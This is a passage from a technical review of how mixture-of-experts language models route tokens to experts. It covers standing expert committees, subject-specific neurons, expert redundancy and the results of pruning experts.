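| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

According to the abstract, the committee consistently captures the majority of the routing weight, but it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers. The shares are still large. In the last layer of OLMoE, three of the 64 experts receive 44% of the weight, while an even split would give them less than 5%.

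The committees look small partly because of step 4. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two experts reached the top $K$ in all nine domains and were still left out of the committee. An expert that ranks first in every domain eliminates all the others, as happens in the first layer of OLMoE. Even if average rank and variance were unrelated, step 4 would keep only about 2.7 of eight candidates on average ($1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac18$). The overlap between domains' top-$K$ lists is a better guide to how many experts they share. Wang, Xu and colleagues divided the number of experts that two domains' lists have in common by the number that appear in either list, and the average was about 0.87 in all three models. In the two models that select eight experts, two domains therefore usually share seven or all eight.

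Reading the router only at the last token probably inflates this overlap. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model is then about to produce a letter regardless of the subject. To check that the result did not depend on MMLU's format, the team repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12 to 66% of the weight.

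However, these committees had mostly different members. In the 14 layers for which the team lists both versions, only eight of the 32 members of the MMLU committees reappear in the committees for web text. In six of these layers, the two committees have no members in common. Step 4 may explain some of this turnover, since it can drop an expert over a small change in rank. But a group that changes this much between datasets is hard to describe as domain-invariant. Membership also depends on the number of experts selected. When the team set $K$ to 6 instead of 8 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

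The committees matter to the model's performance. Switching off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of MMLU questions answered correctly from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. With layer 26's committee off, the model answered 3% of questions correctly and 59% wrongly, which is far worse than guessing, so the change probably disrupted the form of its answers as well as its knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off other experts that run equally often.

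They also propose that committees handle reasoning and syntax while the remaining experts handle knowledge of particular domains. Their evidence is a case study of individual tokens. Words such as *Which*, *Suppose* and *the* went to the same committee members in several domains, whereas chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread across many experts. This shows that these specialist terms aren't confined to a small group of experts, but it doesn't show what the experts that receive them do.

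### Why similar texts use similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain both shared and subject-specific experts by the geometry of the vectors that enter the router. The router is linear, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their vectors:

$$s - s' = W_r(x - x'), \qquad \lVert s - s' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

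Here $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Two tokens with nearly identical vectors must get nearly identical scores, so they usually go to the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound that focuses on the directions in which real token vectors vary most.

Two tokens can share all their experts even if their vectors are very different. OLMoE's router turns 2,048 dimensions into 64 scores, so a vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score. The paper's abstract calls similar vectors "necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its plots support only "sufficient". In the middle layer of five models, pairs of tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but pairs with dissimilar vectors sometimes did too.

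Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same pattern for whole texts when they compared 100 general web pages with 100 pages of mathematics. Texts with similar average vectors used similar experts, and two texts from the same source had more similar vectors than a web page and a mathematics page did. This difference is enough to produce experts that prefer mathematics, because the earlier layers place mathematical text in a different region of the vector space and the router divides up that space. The researchers suggest that the experts in standing committees respond to what all texts have in common, such as syntax.

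Load balancing complicates this explanation. Suppose each token's vector is a shared part $\mu$ plus a part of its own, $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, for a simplified auxiliary loss, that training pushes the router to give $\mu$ the same score for every expert. The shared part then does not affect which experts score highest. This would also explain why balancing over small batches splits subjects across experts, as Lasy and colleagues argue, because the shared part then includes the subject.

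Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they balanced the experts, to test the effect of the auxiliary loss. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between the experts' rows in $W_r$ was 0.57 to 0.63 with the auxiliary loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with score biases. Ahrac et al. conclude that the loss erodes specialisation, but similar rows alone do not establish this. If the rows are similar because they all contain the same component, that component raises every expert's score by the same amount and leaves the selection unchanged.

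*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) tested specialisation more directly, using small models trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. It measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that came from that expert's most common language, averaged over all experts. Most of the models had 270 million parameters and a single layer of 32 experts. When training balanced the load within a single text, experts could specialise by language only if the router used them very unevenly. Balancing over up to 64 texts allowed experts to be both specialised and evenly used. The choice of balancing method mattered much less, and the paper reports that the findings also held in a model with 9.6 billion parameters.

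They also built a router by hand. The best version sent about half of the tokens, those that most clearly belonged to one language, to experts reserved for that language, and let the model learn where to send the rest. It predicted text better than any fully learned router they tried, while reserving experts for all the tokens did worst. So even for languages as distinct as Thai and Hebrew, the best arrangement they found did not separate them completely. Subjects within one language share far more vocabulary and grammar, so separating them completely is probably even less useful.

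### Reading a subject from expert use

If routing follows geometry, an expert's preference for mathematical text shows only that such text tends to have vectors that score highly for that expert. The reason could be notation, style or the expected form of the answer, so the preference doesn't show that the expert does mathematics. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three examples of expert use that would mislead someone trying to match experts to subjects.

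One experiment compared how three MoE models routed solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, the comparison used the experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by one writer. The writer therefore influenced routing about as much as the problem did. But all the text was mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show how much routing differs between mathematics and other subjects, such as law.

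In the second example, the team gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of requests, such as to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which pairs would diverge could not be predicted from the prompts.

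In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts, such as a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, used almost the same experts. The researchers removed all but 12 of the 32 experts from the last two layers, keeping those that ran most often on one handwritten paragraph. This raised prediction error by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but by much more on text that included answers. The researchers suspect that late layers prepare the start of the reply, which has a fixed format in this model. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable effect.

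This last result is a reason for caution about the standing committees, which Wang, Xu and colleagues identified from the end of a prompt. Their late-layer committees may partly reflect the model preparing a multiple-choice answer. An audit based on prompts alone could also miss experts that matter only once the model starts generating text.

### Subject neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subjects among the neurons inside the experts. Their method, routing-aware magnitude profiling, gives each neuron a score for how much it writes to the residual stream on a set of texts $D$. For neuron $j$ of expert $e$, the score is

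$$I_{e,j}(D) = \lVert w_{e,j} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g_e(t)\,h_{e,j}(t)\big)^2}$$

where $h_{e,j}(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $g_e(t)$ is the expert's weight (zero if the router did not select it), and $w_{e,j}$ is the neuron's column in $W_{\text{down}}$, the vector that it writes. Suppose $w_{e,j}$ has length 2 and the expert runs on two tokens of a text, with $g_e h_{e,j}$ equal to 0.3 on one and 0.4 on the other. The neuron's score is then $2\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 1$.

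Zhou and colleagues tested six models on nine groups of 128 documents. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only free text. The researchers split each group in half, selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half, and measured how much the selections overlapped. Two random selections would share 6.25% of their neurons. Selections from two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74%, while those from different groups shared 15 to 24%.

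Part of this gap comes from format and source, because both halves of a group draw on the same datasets. A stricter test compares free text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject. The two formats shared 35% of their top neurons, averaged over the six models and four cut-offs from 1% to 12.5%. Different subjects in the same format shared about 15% for free text and 21% for multiple choice, averaged the same way. Subject therefore affects which neurons matter even when the format changes, though less than the main figures suggest.

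Differences in vocabulary don't explain the result either. The team repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every half of every group. Overlap between different groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so which neurons subjects share depends partly on which tokens they share. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained at 37 to 43 percentage points, so the models rely on different neurons for the same token in different kinds of text.

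These neurons are unevenly distributed over the experts. To find where each subject is concentrated, Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that were in the top set for exactly one group, which made up 28 to 40% of each set. They then computed the enrichment of group $d$ in expert $e$:

$$F = \frac{x_d / s}{m_d / S}$$

where $x_d$ is the number of neurons exclusive to $d$ in the expert, $s$ is the expert's total number of exclusive neurons, and $m_d$ and $S$ are the same counts for the whole layer. They call an expert enriched if $F$ is above 1 and the excess is statistically significant.

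For example, if a layer has 2,000 exclusive neurons and 300 of them (15%) belong to mathematics, then an expert with 40 exclusive neurons, 16 of them (40%) for mathematics, has an enrichment of $0.40/0.15 \approx 2.7$. Mathematical neurons are clearly concentrated in this expert, yet 24 of its 40 exclusive neurons belong to other groups.

The table gives the results at the 6.25% cut-off. The last column shows how much larger a share of routing the enriched experts receive on their own group's documents than on other groups' documents. This was measured on the half of the documents that was not used to identify those experts.

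| Model | Total parameters (billions) | $N$ | Overlap within / across groups | Experts enriched for a group | Their share of its exclusive neurons | Extra share of routing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 | 64 | 74% / 24% | 17% | 72% | 13.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 | 60 | 58% / 15% | 23% | 66% | 3.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | about 30 | 64 | 70% / 19% | 18% | 83% | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 128 | 66% / 16% | 16% | 83% | 26.0 |
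| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 256 | 66% / 20% | 14% | 83% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 256 | 66% / 19% | 13% | 83% | 20.7 |

Between 13 and 23% of the experts are enriched for each group, and these experts hold 66 to 83% of that group's exclusive neurons. Across the nine groups, the average expert is enriched for between one and two.

Subject structure can exist even though most experts serve several subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a subject group receive 40% of that group's routing and 14% of the routing of each other group. If all nine groups supplied equal amounts of text, only about 26% of the tokens sent to these experts would come from the group they are enriched for. That is well above the 11% expected by chance, but too low to call them experts "for" that group. The remaining 60% of the group's routing goes to experts that are not enriched for it, so an auditor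 who inspected only the experts enriched for medicine would miss most of what the model does with medical text.

In OLMoE, the enriched experts receive 30% of their own group's routing and 17% of other groups', a ratio of 1.8. This is consistent with Park and colleagues, who found no OLMoE expert that met their two-to-one criterion.

If the router sends an expert many mathematical tokens, all of the expert's neurons build up higher scores for mathematics, so the neuron scores could reflect only how the router assigns tokens. To check this, Zhou and colleagues adjusted each score for the number of tokens the expert received. Overlap within groups fell to between 49 and 64%, and overlap across groups was 16 to 27%. The median correlations between enrichment and routing also fell, from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. Routing therefore accounts for a good part of the pattern, but different subjects also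 rely on different neurons within the same expert.

Switching off the top-scoring 10% of neurons for multiple-choice chat questions reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, from 70% to 49%. That is no better than guessing, since each question has two options. Removing the same number of low-scoring neurons left accuracy at 72%. This confirms that the scores identify important neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons are important only for multiple-choice chat questions.

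### Changes during training

Xue and colleagues and the OLMoE developers found that the router settles early in training. To test whether the neurons settle too, Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by importance at successive checkpoints of OLMoE and an OpenMoE model. They also ranked whole experts by the summed importance of their neurons.

During pre-training, neuron rankings at consecutive checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE. For expert rankings, the median was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.92 in OpenMoE. The small changes between checkpoints accumulated, so the correlation between the first and last neuron rankings was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

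Expert rankings would look more stable even if neurons only fluctuated at random, because a sum over many neurons averages the fluctuations out. Two further results suggest that the changes are more than noise. The team picked out transitions in which at most 5% of the routing moved between experts but the correlation for neurons was below 0.90. On different documents, 209 of these 240 transitions in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. Of the 1% of neurons in OLMoE whose importance changed most, 89% changed in the same direction on the new documents.

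An expert can therefore keep receiving much the same tokens while the neurons it uses to process them change. A description based on routing records from early in training might still be accurate at the end, but one based on neurons might not. The subject structure itself appears early, since neuron sets already overlapped far more within groups than across them after 20 billion tokens.

Of the stages after pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, changed the neurons' importance rankings the most. The median correlation between rankings before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model family. Later stages, including training on preferences between answers, left the rankings almost unchanged, with medians above 0.99. An auditor would need to redo a neuron-level analysis after supervised fine-tuning but could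 probably keep most of it through the later stages. However, the correlations only compare importance, and a neuron could keep its rank while responding to something new.

### Real and apparent conflicts

The standing committees and the subject neurons can coexist, and both appear in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The procedure for finding committees discards any expert that is important in only a few domains, while the analysis of exclusive neurons discards any neuron important for more than one group, which removes 60 to 72% of each top set. Each method therefore removes most of what the other is designed to find. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used only the last token of each question, whereas Zhou and colleagues used up to 2,048 tokens per document.

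The geometric account is also compatible with subject neurons, because it explains why text on one subject tends to reach the same experts but doesn't predict which neurons respond inside them. Lasy and colleagues' superposed specialisation hypothesis would also predict mixed experts, although nine broad groups are too coarse to test a claim about micro-domains.

Studies disagree about the experts outside the committees. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe them as handling the knowledge of particular domains, but if about three quarters of the tokens that reach even a subject's enriched experts come from outside that subject, few experts are likely to be specialists in that sense. Zhou and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they measured routing and neurons over whole documents.

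The papers also disagree about load balancing. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that losses that enforce even use of experts work against a natural tendency to centralise, but they did not train any models to test this. Falke and colleagues found in experiments that using experts evenly conflicted with specialisation mainly when training balanced the load over very few texts.

None of these studies establishes a trend with model size. Wang, Xu and colleagues come closest, reporting that routing weight is more concentrated in models with more experts. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 when a few get almost everything. The averages were 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But if a layer with $N$ experts always used the same $K$ equally, its coefficient would be $1 - K/N$, or 0.88,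 0.91 and 0.94 for the three models. The increase therefore comes almost entirely from sparser routing.

The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested show no steady trend with size either. The extra share of routing that enriched experts receive is larger in the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE than in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. It is largest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is smaller than the two 35-billion-parameter models. The *DBES* comparison in the previous section also found almost no difference between the reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B.

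Repeating the neuron analysis on Qwen3-235B-A22B would show whether its experts are as mixed as those of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This would need only 1,152 documents and no extra training, but the larger model would not fit on the single graphics processor that Zhou and colleagues used for each of their models. If developers balanced the two models over different numbers of texts, that difference could change how sharply subjects separate and be mistaken for an effect of size.

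## Redundant and interchangeable experts

Even an accurate description of an expert may not tell an auditor where a model handles a concept, because other experts in the same layer may be able to do the same job. Suppose one expert promotes closing brackets, and a second does so whenever the first is missing. Deleting the first expert then changes little. An auditor who deleted it might conclude that its label was wrong, or assume that the model can no longer close brackets.

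The four-expert layer from the first section shows how one expert can replace another. Its router scores were 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so the layer ran experts 1 and 3 and wrote (0.73, 1.08) to the residual stream. If someone deletes expert 3, the router selects expert 2 instead, with weights of 0.82 for expert 1 and 0.18 for expert 2. If expert 2 is an exact copy of expert 3, the layer writes (0.82, 0.73), which still promotes the closing brace, but less strongly. If expert 2 returns (0, −4), the layer writes (0.82, −0.73) and makes the brace less likely.

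Deleting an expert can also be harmless when no other expert takes over. The deleted expert may write only short vectors, later layers may make up for the loss, or the test may not depend on what the expert does. Most redundancy experiments can't distinguish these cases. Their main results come from models with 7 to 57 billion parameters, well short of frontier scale.

### Similar experts

The most direct approach is to compare the experts themselves. *UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier findings. According to *SD-MoE* (2026), experts in the same layer of Qwen and DeepSeek models have very similar dominant subspaces, meaning their weight matrices stretch inputs most strongly in nearly the same directions. In *SERE*, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the router's chosen expert with the most similar one in the same layer, and accuracy held up in three models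 with 14 to 30 billion parameters.

Two experts can have very similar outputs but opposite effects on a prediction. If they return (10, 1) and (10, −1) for the same token, the cosine similarity of their outputs is 0.98. If the second dimension determines whether the model predicts a closing brace or some other token, the experts have opposite effects on that choice. Experts in one layer may well share a large component that every token needs, just as the rows of a router can share a component that has no effect on which experts it selects.

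According to the same summary, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *DiEP* that experts were most similar in the deep layers, and that removing about half of Mixtral-8x7B's experts reduced its quality by about 8%. Mixtral may not be representative of other models, though. Xue and colleagues suspect that its developers made its experts by copying one dense network, in which case some of the similarity is left over from the start of training.

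### A random router in one layer

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the router's choices matter. In three models, they replaced the router with uniform random assignment in each layer of the deeper half of the network, one layer at a time. They measured accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks after each replacement and averaged the results.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Routed layers | Accuracy with learned routing | Accuracy with one random layer | Drop (points) |
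|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 | 24 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 26 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 48 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.0 |

The intervention replaces nearly all of the experts that the router would have picked in the chosen layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random set of eight from the layer's 128 experts has an average of only 0.5 experts in common with the router's set ($8^2/128$). Huang and colleagues conclude that the experts in a deep layer are only weakly differentiated.

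The other layers kept their learned routers, so small average drops don't show that routing is dispensable. If the losses added up, randomising all 24 deep layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B would lower its average score by about 23 points. Guessing on these benchmarks would average 35%, so the model has only 38 points to lose. The true drop could be larger or smaller, since later layers may correct an error in one layer but not errors in many. The smaller drop in the largest model may also just reflect its depth, because each of its 48 layers does a smaller share of the computation.

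Averaging over layers could also hide a few layers that matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has about 13 layers in its deeper half, so if one lost 15 points and the other 12 lost nothing, the average drop would be 1.2. This is a realistic worry because the model's MMLU score collapsed when Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the standing committee in a single layer, and random routing would usually leave those experts out too. The two results may also be compatible because many of the failures in the MMLU experiment were missing answers, which a benchmark that only compares the probabilities of fixed options would not detect.

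The DeepSeek figures may also understate the effect of random routing. Before any change, the model scored 54.9% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. *MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the same benchmark. If something in the test setup had already lowered the model's scores, they had less room to fall under random routing.

A useful control would have been to switch off all the layer's routed experts. If that also lowered the score by only a point, the result would show that the layer contributes little, not that its experts are interchangeable. The closest available comparison is a rough one, from a baseline that Zhang and colleagues used for their own method. They removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, choosing those that seemed least important. This lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on nine benchmarks by 9.4 points, or about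 0.8 points per layer, which is no more than the loss from random routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite the loss was about 2 points per layer, so randomly chosen experts there were probably better than none.

Huang and colleagues found that how interchangeable experts are depends on how the model is trained. Developers normally assign each expert to one layer before training begins. UniPool lets every layer use every expert for the first 2,000 training steps, then permanently assigns each expert to one layer based on which layers have been using it. They compared the two approaches in models with about 2.6 billion parameters and 24 layers of eight experts. Random routing in one deep layer lowered performance by 1.3 points in the ordinary model and 3.3 points in the UniPool model, although each layer had the same number of experts.

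With learned routing, the UniPool model scored 47.1% and the ordinary one 45.1%. With random routing in one layer, both scored about 43.8%. So even if experts in today's models are partly interchangeable, that need not be true of every MoE model. Huang and colleagues caution that their test measures sensitivity to routing and does not prove that the assignment of experts to layers caused the difference.

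### Removing experts

The largest body of evidence on redundancy comes from pruning, in which engineers delete experts to save memory. They run the model on a sample of text, called calibration data, score the experts, and remove those with the lowest scores.

MoNE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, scores expert $i$ by

$$\phi_i = \lVert \sigma_i \rVert \; \bar{g}_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of each entry of the expert's output, and $\bar{g}_i$ is its average routing weight. Both cover only the tokens that the router sends to the expert. MoNE replaces each removed expert with a constant vector, the expert's average output, and the router can still select this vector.

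Zhang and colleagues describe $\bar{g}_i$ as access frequency, but the formula doesn't count how often the expert runs, so an expert that runs rarely but with high weight can keep a high score. An expert that writes nearly the same vector for every token satisfies the output claim about as well as an expert can, because a single description covers its effect. Yet MoNE would treat it as redundant and replace it with a constant vector that preserves its effect. A model that works well after this kind of pruning may therefore retain some of what the removed experts did.

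The table shows the largest share of experts that Zhang and colleagues removed without losing more than one point, and the effect of removing 25%. They calibrated on 100 samples of general text and did not retrain the models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Share removed within one point | Average of nine benchmarks, before → after 25% | MMLU, before → after 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 | 16% | 66.6 → 61.0 | 53.5 → 40.1 |
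| Moonlight | 16 | 16% | 71.6 → 69.1 | 67.3 → 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 | 20% | 67.2 → 66.1 | 55.0 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 24% | 73.8 → 72.7 | 77.8 → 74.0 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57 | 25% | 71.9 → 71.8 | 74.1 → 71.6 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that larger MoE models contain more redundant experts. The two largest models do tolerate the most pruning, but their exact limits are unclear. Qwen2-57B-A14B lost only 0.14 points with 25% of its experts pruned, so it could probably have tolerated more pruning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, pruning 25% of experts instead of 24% removes only about one more per layer, yet the loss rose from 0.15 points to 1.07. Either some of those experts were unusually important or the scores are noisy.

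The averages also hide which abilities a model loses. When Zhang and colleagues removed half of Moonlight's experts, its common-sense score on WinoGrande fell only from 71.1 to 70.2, and its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 81.1 to 78.8. But its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 67.3 to 23.6, slightly worse than guessing.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, choose the experts to keep as a set, because an expert's importance depends on which others remain. Let $V_i$ be everything that expert $i$ writes on the calibration text, and $R$ the part of the layer's output that the chosen experts do not yet account for. At each step, the method adds the expert with the largest gain:

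$$\Delta_i = 2\,\langle R, V_i \rangle - \lVert V_i \rVert^2$$

Suppose experts 1 and 2 both write (1, 0) and expert 3 writes (0, 1), so the full output is (2, 1). At first, the gains are 3, 3 and 1. Once the method has chosen expert 1, $R$ is (1, 1), and experts 2 and 3 both have a gain of 1. Expert 2's gain falls from 3 to 1 because its copy is already in the set. Scoring each expert separately would not show this drop.

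The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, where guessing would score about 0.33.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | All experts | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.447 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 0.519 | 0.510 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.597 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 0.641 | 0.615 | 0.569 |

These results are less consistent with a trend by model size. Mixtral is the largest of the four models, but it lost more than Qwen3-30B-A3B at both levels. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so removing half leaves four, and the method has far fewer sets of experts to choose from than in a layer of 128. The number of experts could therefore explain part of the tolerance that seems to come from size.

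Layers also differ in how many experts they can spare, so a single pruning figure for a whole model is a poor guide to any particular layer. The OMP-MoE pruning method can keep more experts in some layers than in others, for the same total. At 50% pruning, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.618 to 0.643 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.468 to 0.489 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Stronger models may also tolerate pruning better because the benchmarks are easier for them. A model that assigns the correct option a probability of 95% can still choose it after a disturbance that would change the answer of a model that assigns it 55%. Measuring how much pruning changes each model's predicted probabilities on ordinary text would be a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on whether the correct option remains the most likely.

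### Copies or spare capacity

Merging experts works much worse than carefully removing them, which suggests that redundant experts are not copies of one another, since copies could be merged with little loss. In the OMP-MoE experiments, halving the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with MC-SMoE, an existing merging method, reduced accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.682 to 0.384, not far above guessing. Accuracy was 0.536 with HC-SMoE, another merging method, and 0.643 when experts were removed with OMP-MoE. Lasby and colleagues argue in *REAP* that merging inevitably loses information because it blends distinct specialised features.

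The failure of merging suggests, but does not prove, that most experts are not copies. Averaging the weights of two experts can produce a useless expert even if both compute the same function, because their neurons may be in a different order. MC-SMoE includes a step to align the neurons before averaging, but this may not always work.

Individual experts also contain spare capacity. *SlimMoE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared removing whole experts with keeping them all and removing the least important neurons from each. The model was Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42 billion parameters and 16 experts per layer, each with 6,400 neurons. With half of the expert parameters left, removing neurons gave a score of 63.8 on what appears to be MMLU, compared with 53.4 for removing whole experts by a similar measure of importance, 48.6 for removing the least-used experts, and 38.5 for merging experts.

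The SlimMoE researchers take this as a sign that every expert contains specialised knowledge. They may be right, but part of the advantage probably comes from removing smaller units. Each layer has 102,400 neurons and only 16 experts, so a method that chooses which neurons to remove has far more ways to keep the important ones. The result does show that a wide expert can lose many neurons and still keep much of its function, so a neuron-by-neuron account of an expert may include many neurons that hardly matter.

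Experts can also become interchangeable with a little more training. Zhang and colleagues removed 25% of OLMoE's experts using either MoNE or a simpler method that relies only on routing scores. The average score was 61.0 with MoNE and 50.1 with the simpler method, compared with 66.6 for the full model. After training on 2 billion more tokens, the two pruned models scored 64.2 and 64.1. The remaining experts made up for most of the loss, and it no longer mattered much which ones were missing. MMLU recovered less, reaching about 43 in both models compared with 53.5 before pruning. General skills seem easier for other experts to take over than factual knowledge, at least after this amount of training.

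### Experts that matter for mathematics

If all experts were interchangeable, researchers could use any text to decide which ones to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They pruned instruction-tuned versions of their five models twice, calibrating once on general text and once on 100 training examples from the benchmark.

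| Model | GSM8K, unpruned | GSM8K, general calibration | GSM8K, own calibration | MATH, unpruned | MATH, general calibration | MATH, own calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 8.0 | 67.5 | 18.6 | 2.5 | 18.2 |
| Moonlight | 77.0 | 51.9 | 76.7 | 39.3 | 6.6 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 66.5 | 37.1 | 63.8 | 18.6 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.9 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 46.9 | 9.9 | 48.5 |
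| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 69.9 | 64.9 | 52.9 | 31.3 | 22.8 | 29.6 |

Pruning Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its MATH score by about four fifths when calibrated on general text, but did not lower it when calibrated on mathematical text. Some experts must therefore matter much more for mathematics than for general text. OLMoE still scored 65.3 on GSM8K after pruning calibrated on MATH, so the benefit carried over between benchmarks and the method did not merely preserve experts that suit the wording of one dataset.

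Qwen2-57B-A14B is an exception on GSM8K, where calibrating on the benchmark's own examples gave a worse result than calibrating on general text. Zhang and colleagues don't state what share of experts they removed in these tests, so readers can't match the losses with the percentages in their main results.

These experts may not specialize in mathematics. Solutions to both benchmarks contain many numbers, equations and steps of reasoning, and the important experts could respond to any of these. They could also handle other subjects, as the enriched experts in Zhou and colleagues' study do. Zhang and colleagues tested the specially calibrated models only on mathematics. If those models had also been tested on history or law and failed, the evidence that different subjects need different experts would be stronger.

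The same pattern appears with another pruning method. When OMP-MoE removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, the model kept 93% of its average score on six general benchmarks but only 60% of its GSM8K score, which fell from 0.891 to 0.531. The comparison is imperfect because a word problem requires many correct steps in a row, while a multiple-choice question requires only one choice. A small increase in the error rate per step could therefore lower GSM8K sharply without any loss specific to mathematics. This explains Zhang and colleagues' results less well, because their scores on the same benchmark varied widely depending on which experts they kept.

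### Harmless removal and specialisation

Experts can be specialised even when pruning succeeds, because pruning can remove an expert for a rare subject without affecting benchmarks that never test that subject. The Iranian geography expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a likely example.

Even when a benchmark tests a subject, a model can lose its ability in that subject with little effect on the average. MMLU's 57 subjects together make up one ninth of the average that Zhang and colleagues report. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and pruning reduces it to guessing in some of them, a loss of 50 points in each. If all subjects have equal weight, each loss lowers the MMLU score by 50/57 ≈ 0.88 points and the nine-benchmark average by about 0.1 points. The model could therefore lose ten whole subjects and still meet the one-point limit.

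Removing an expert can also do great damage even if the expert has no specialty, as when Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off experts that nearly every subject uses. Damage on a benchmark shows only that the model needs the expert for that benchmark, but a deletion that harms some inputs much more than others, as Park and colleagues' deletion of Monet's Python experts did, shows that the expert specialises.

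An auditor could test a single labelled expert the same way, by measuring how deleting it changes the model's predictions on text that fits the label and on similar text that doesn't. For comparison, the auditor should also separately delete another expert that runs equally often on text that fits the label. If deleting the labelled expert changes nothing, the routing records show which experts the router selected in its place. Deleting those too would show whether they had taken over its function or whether the model's predictions never depended on that function.

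Larger models appear to tolerate more pruning, which could result from more specialisation as well as from more redundancy. If their experts are narrower, a fixed set of benchmarks needs a smaller share of them, and engineers can remove more without lowering the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B fits the specialisation explanation at least in part, since it lost little on general benchmarks when engineers removed a quarter of its experts but lost most of its MATH score when they chose the wrong ones. General averages are compatible with both explanations, so tests of individual subjects are needed to show whether the same holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

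## Expert sequences across layers

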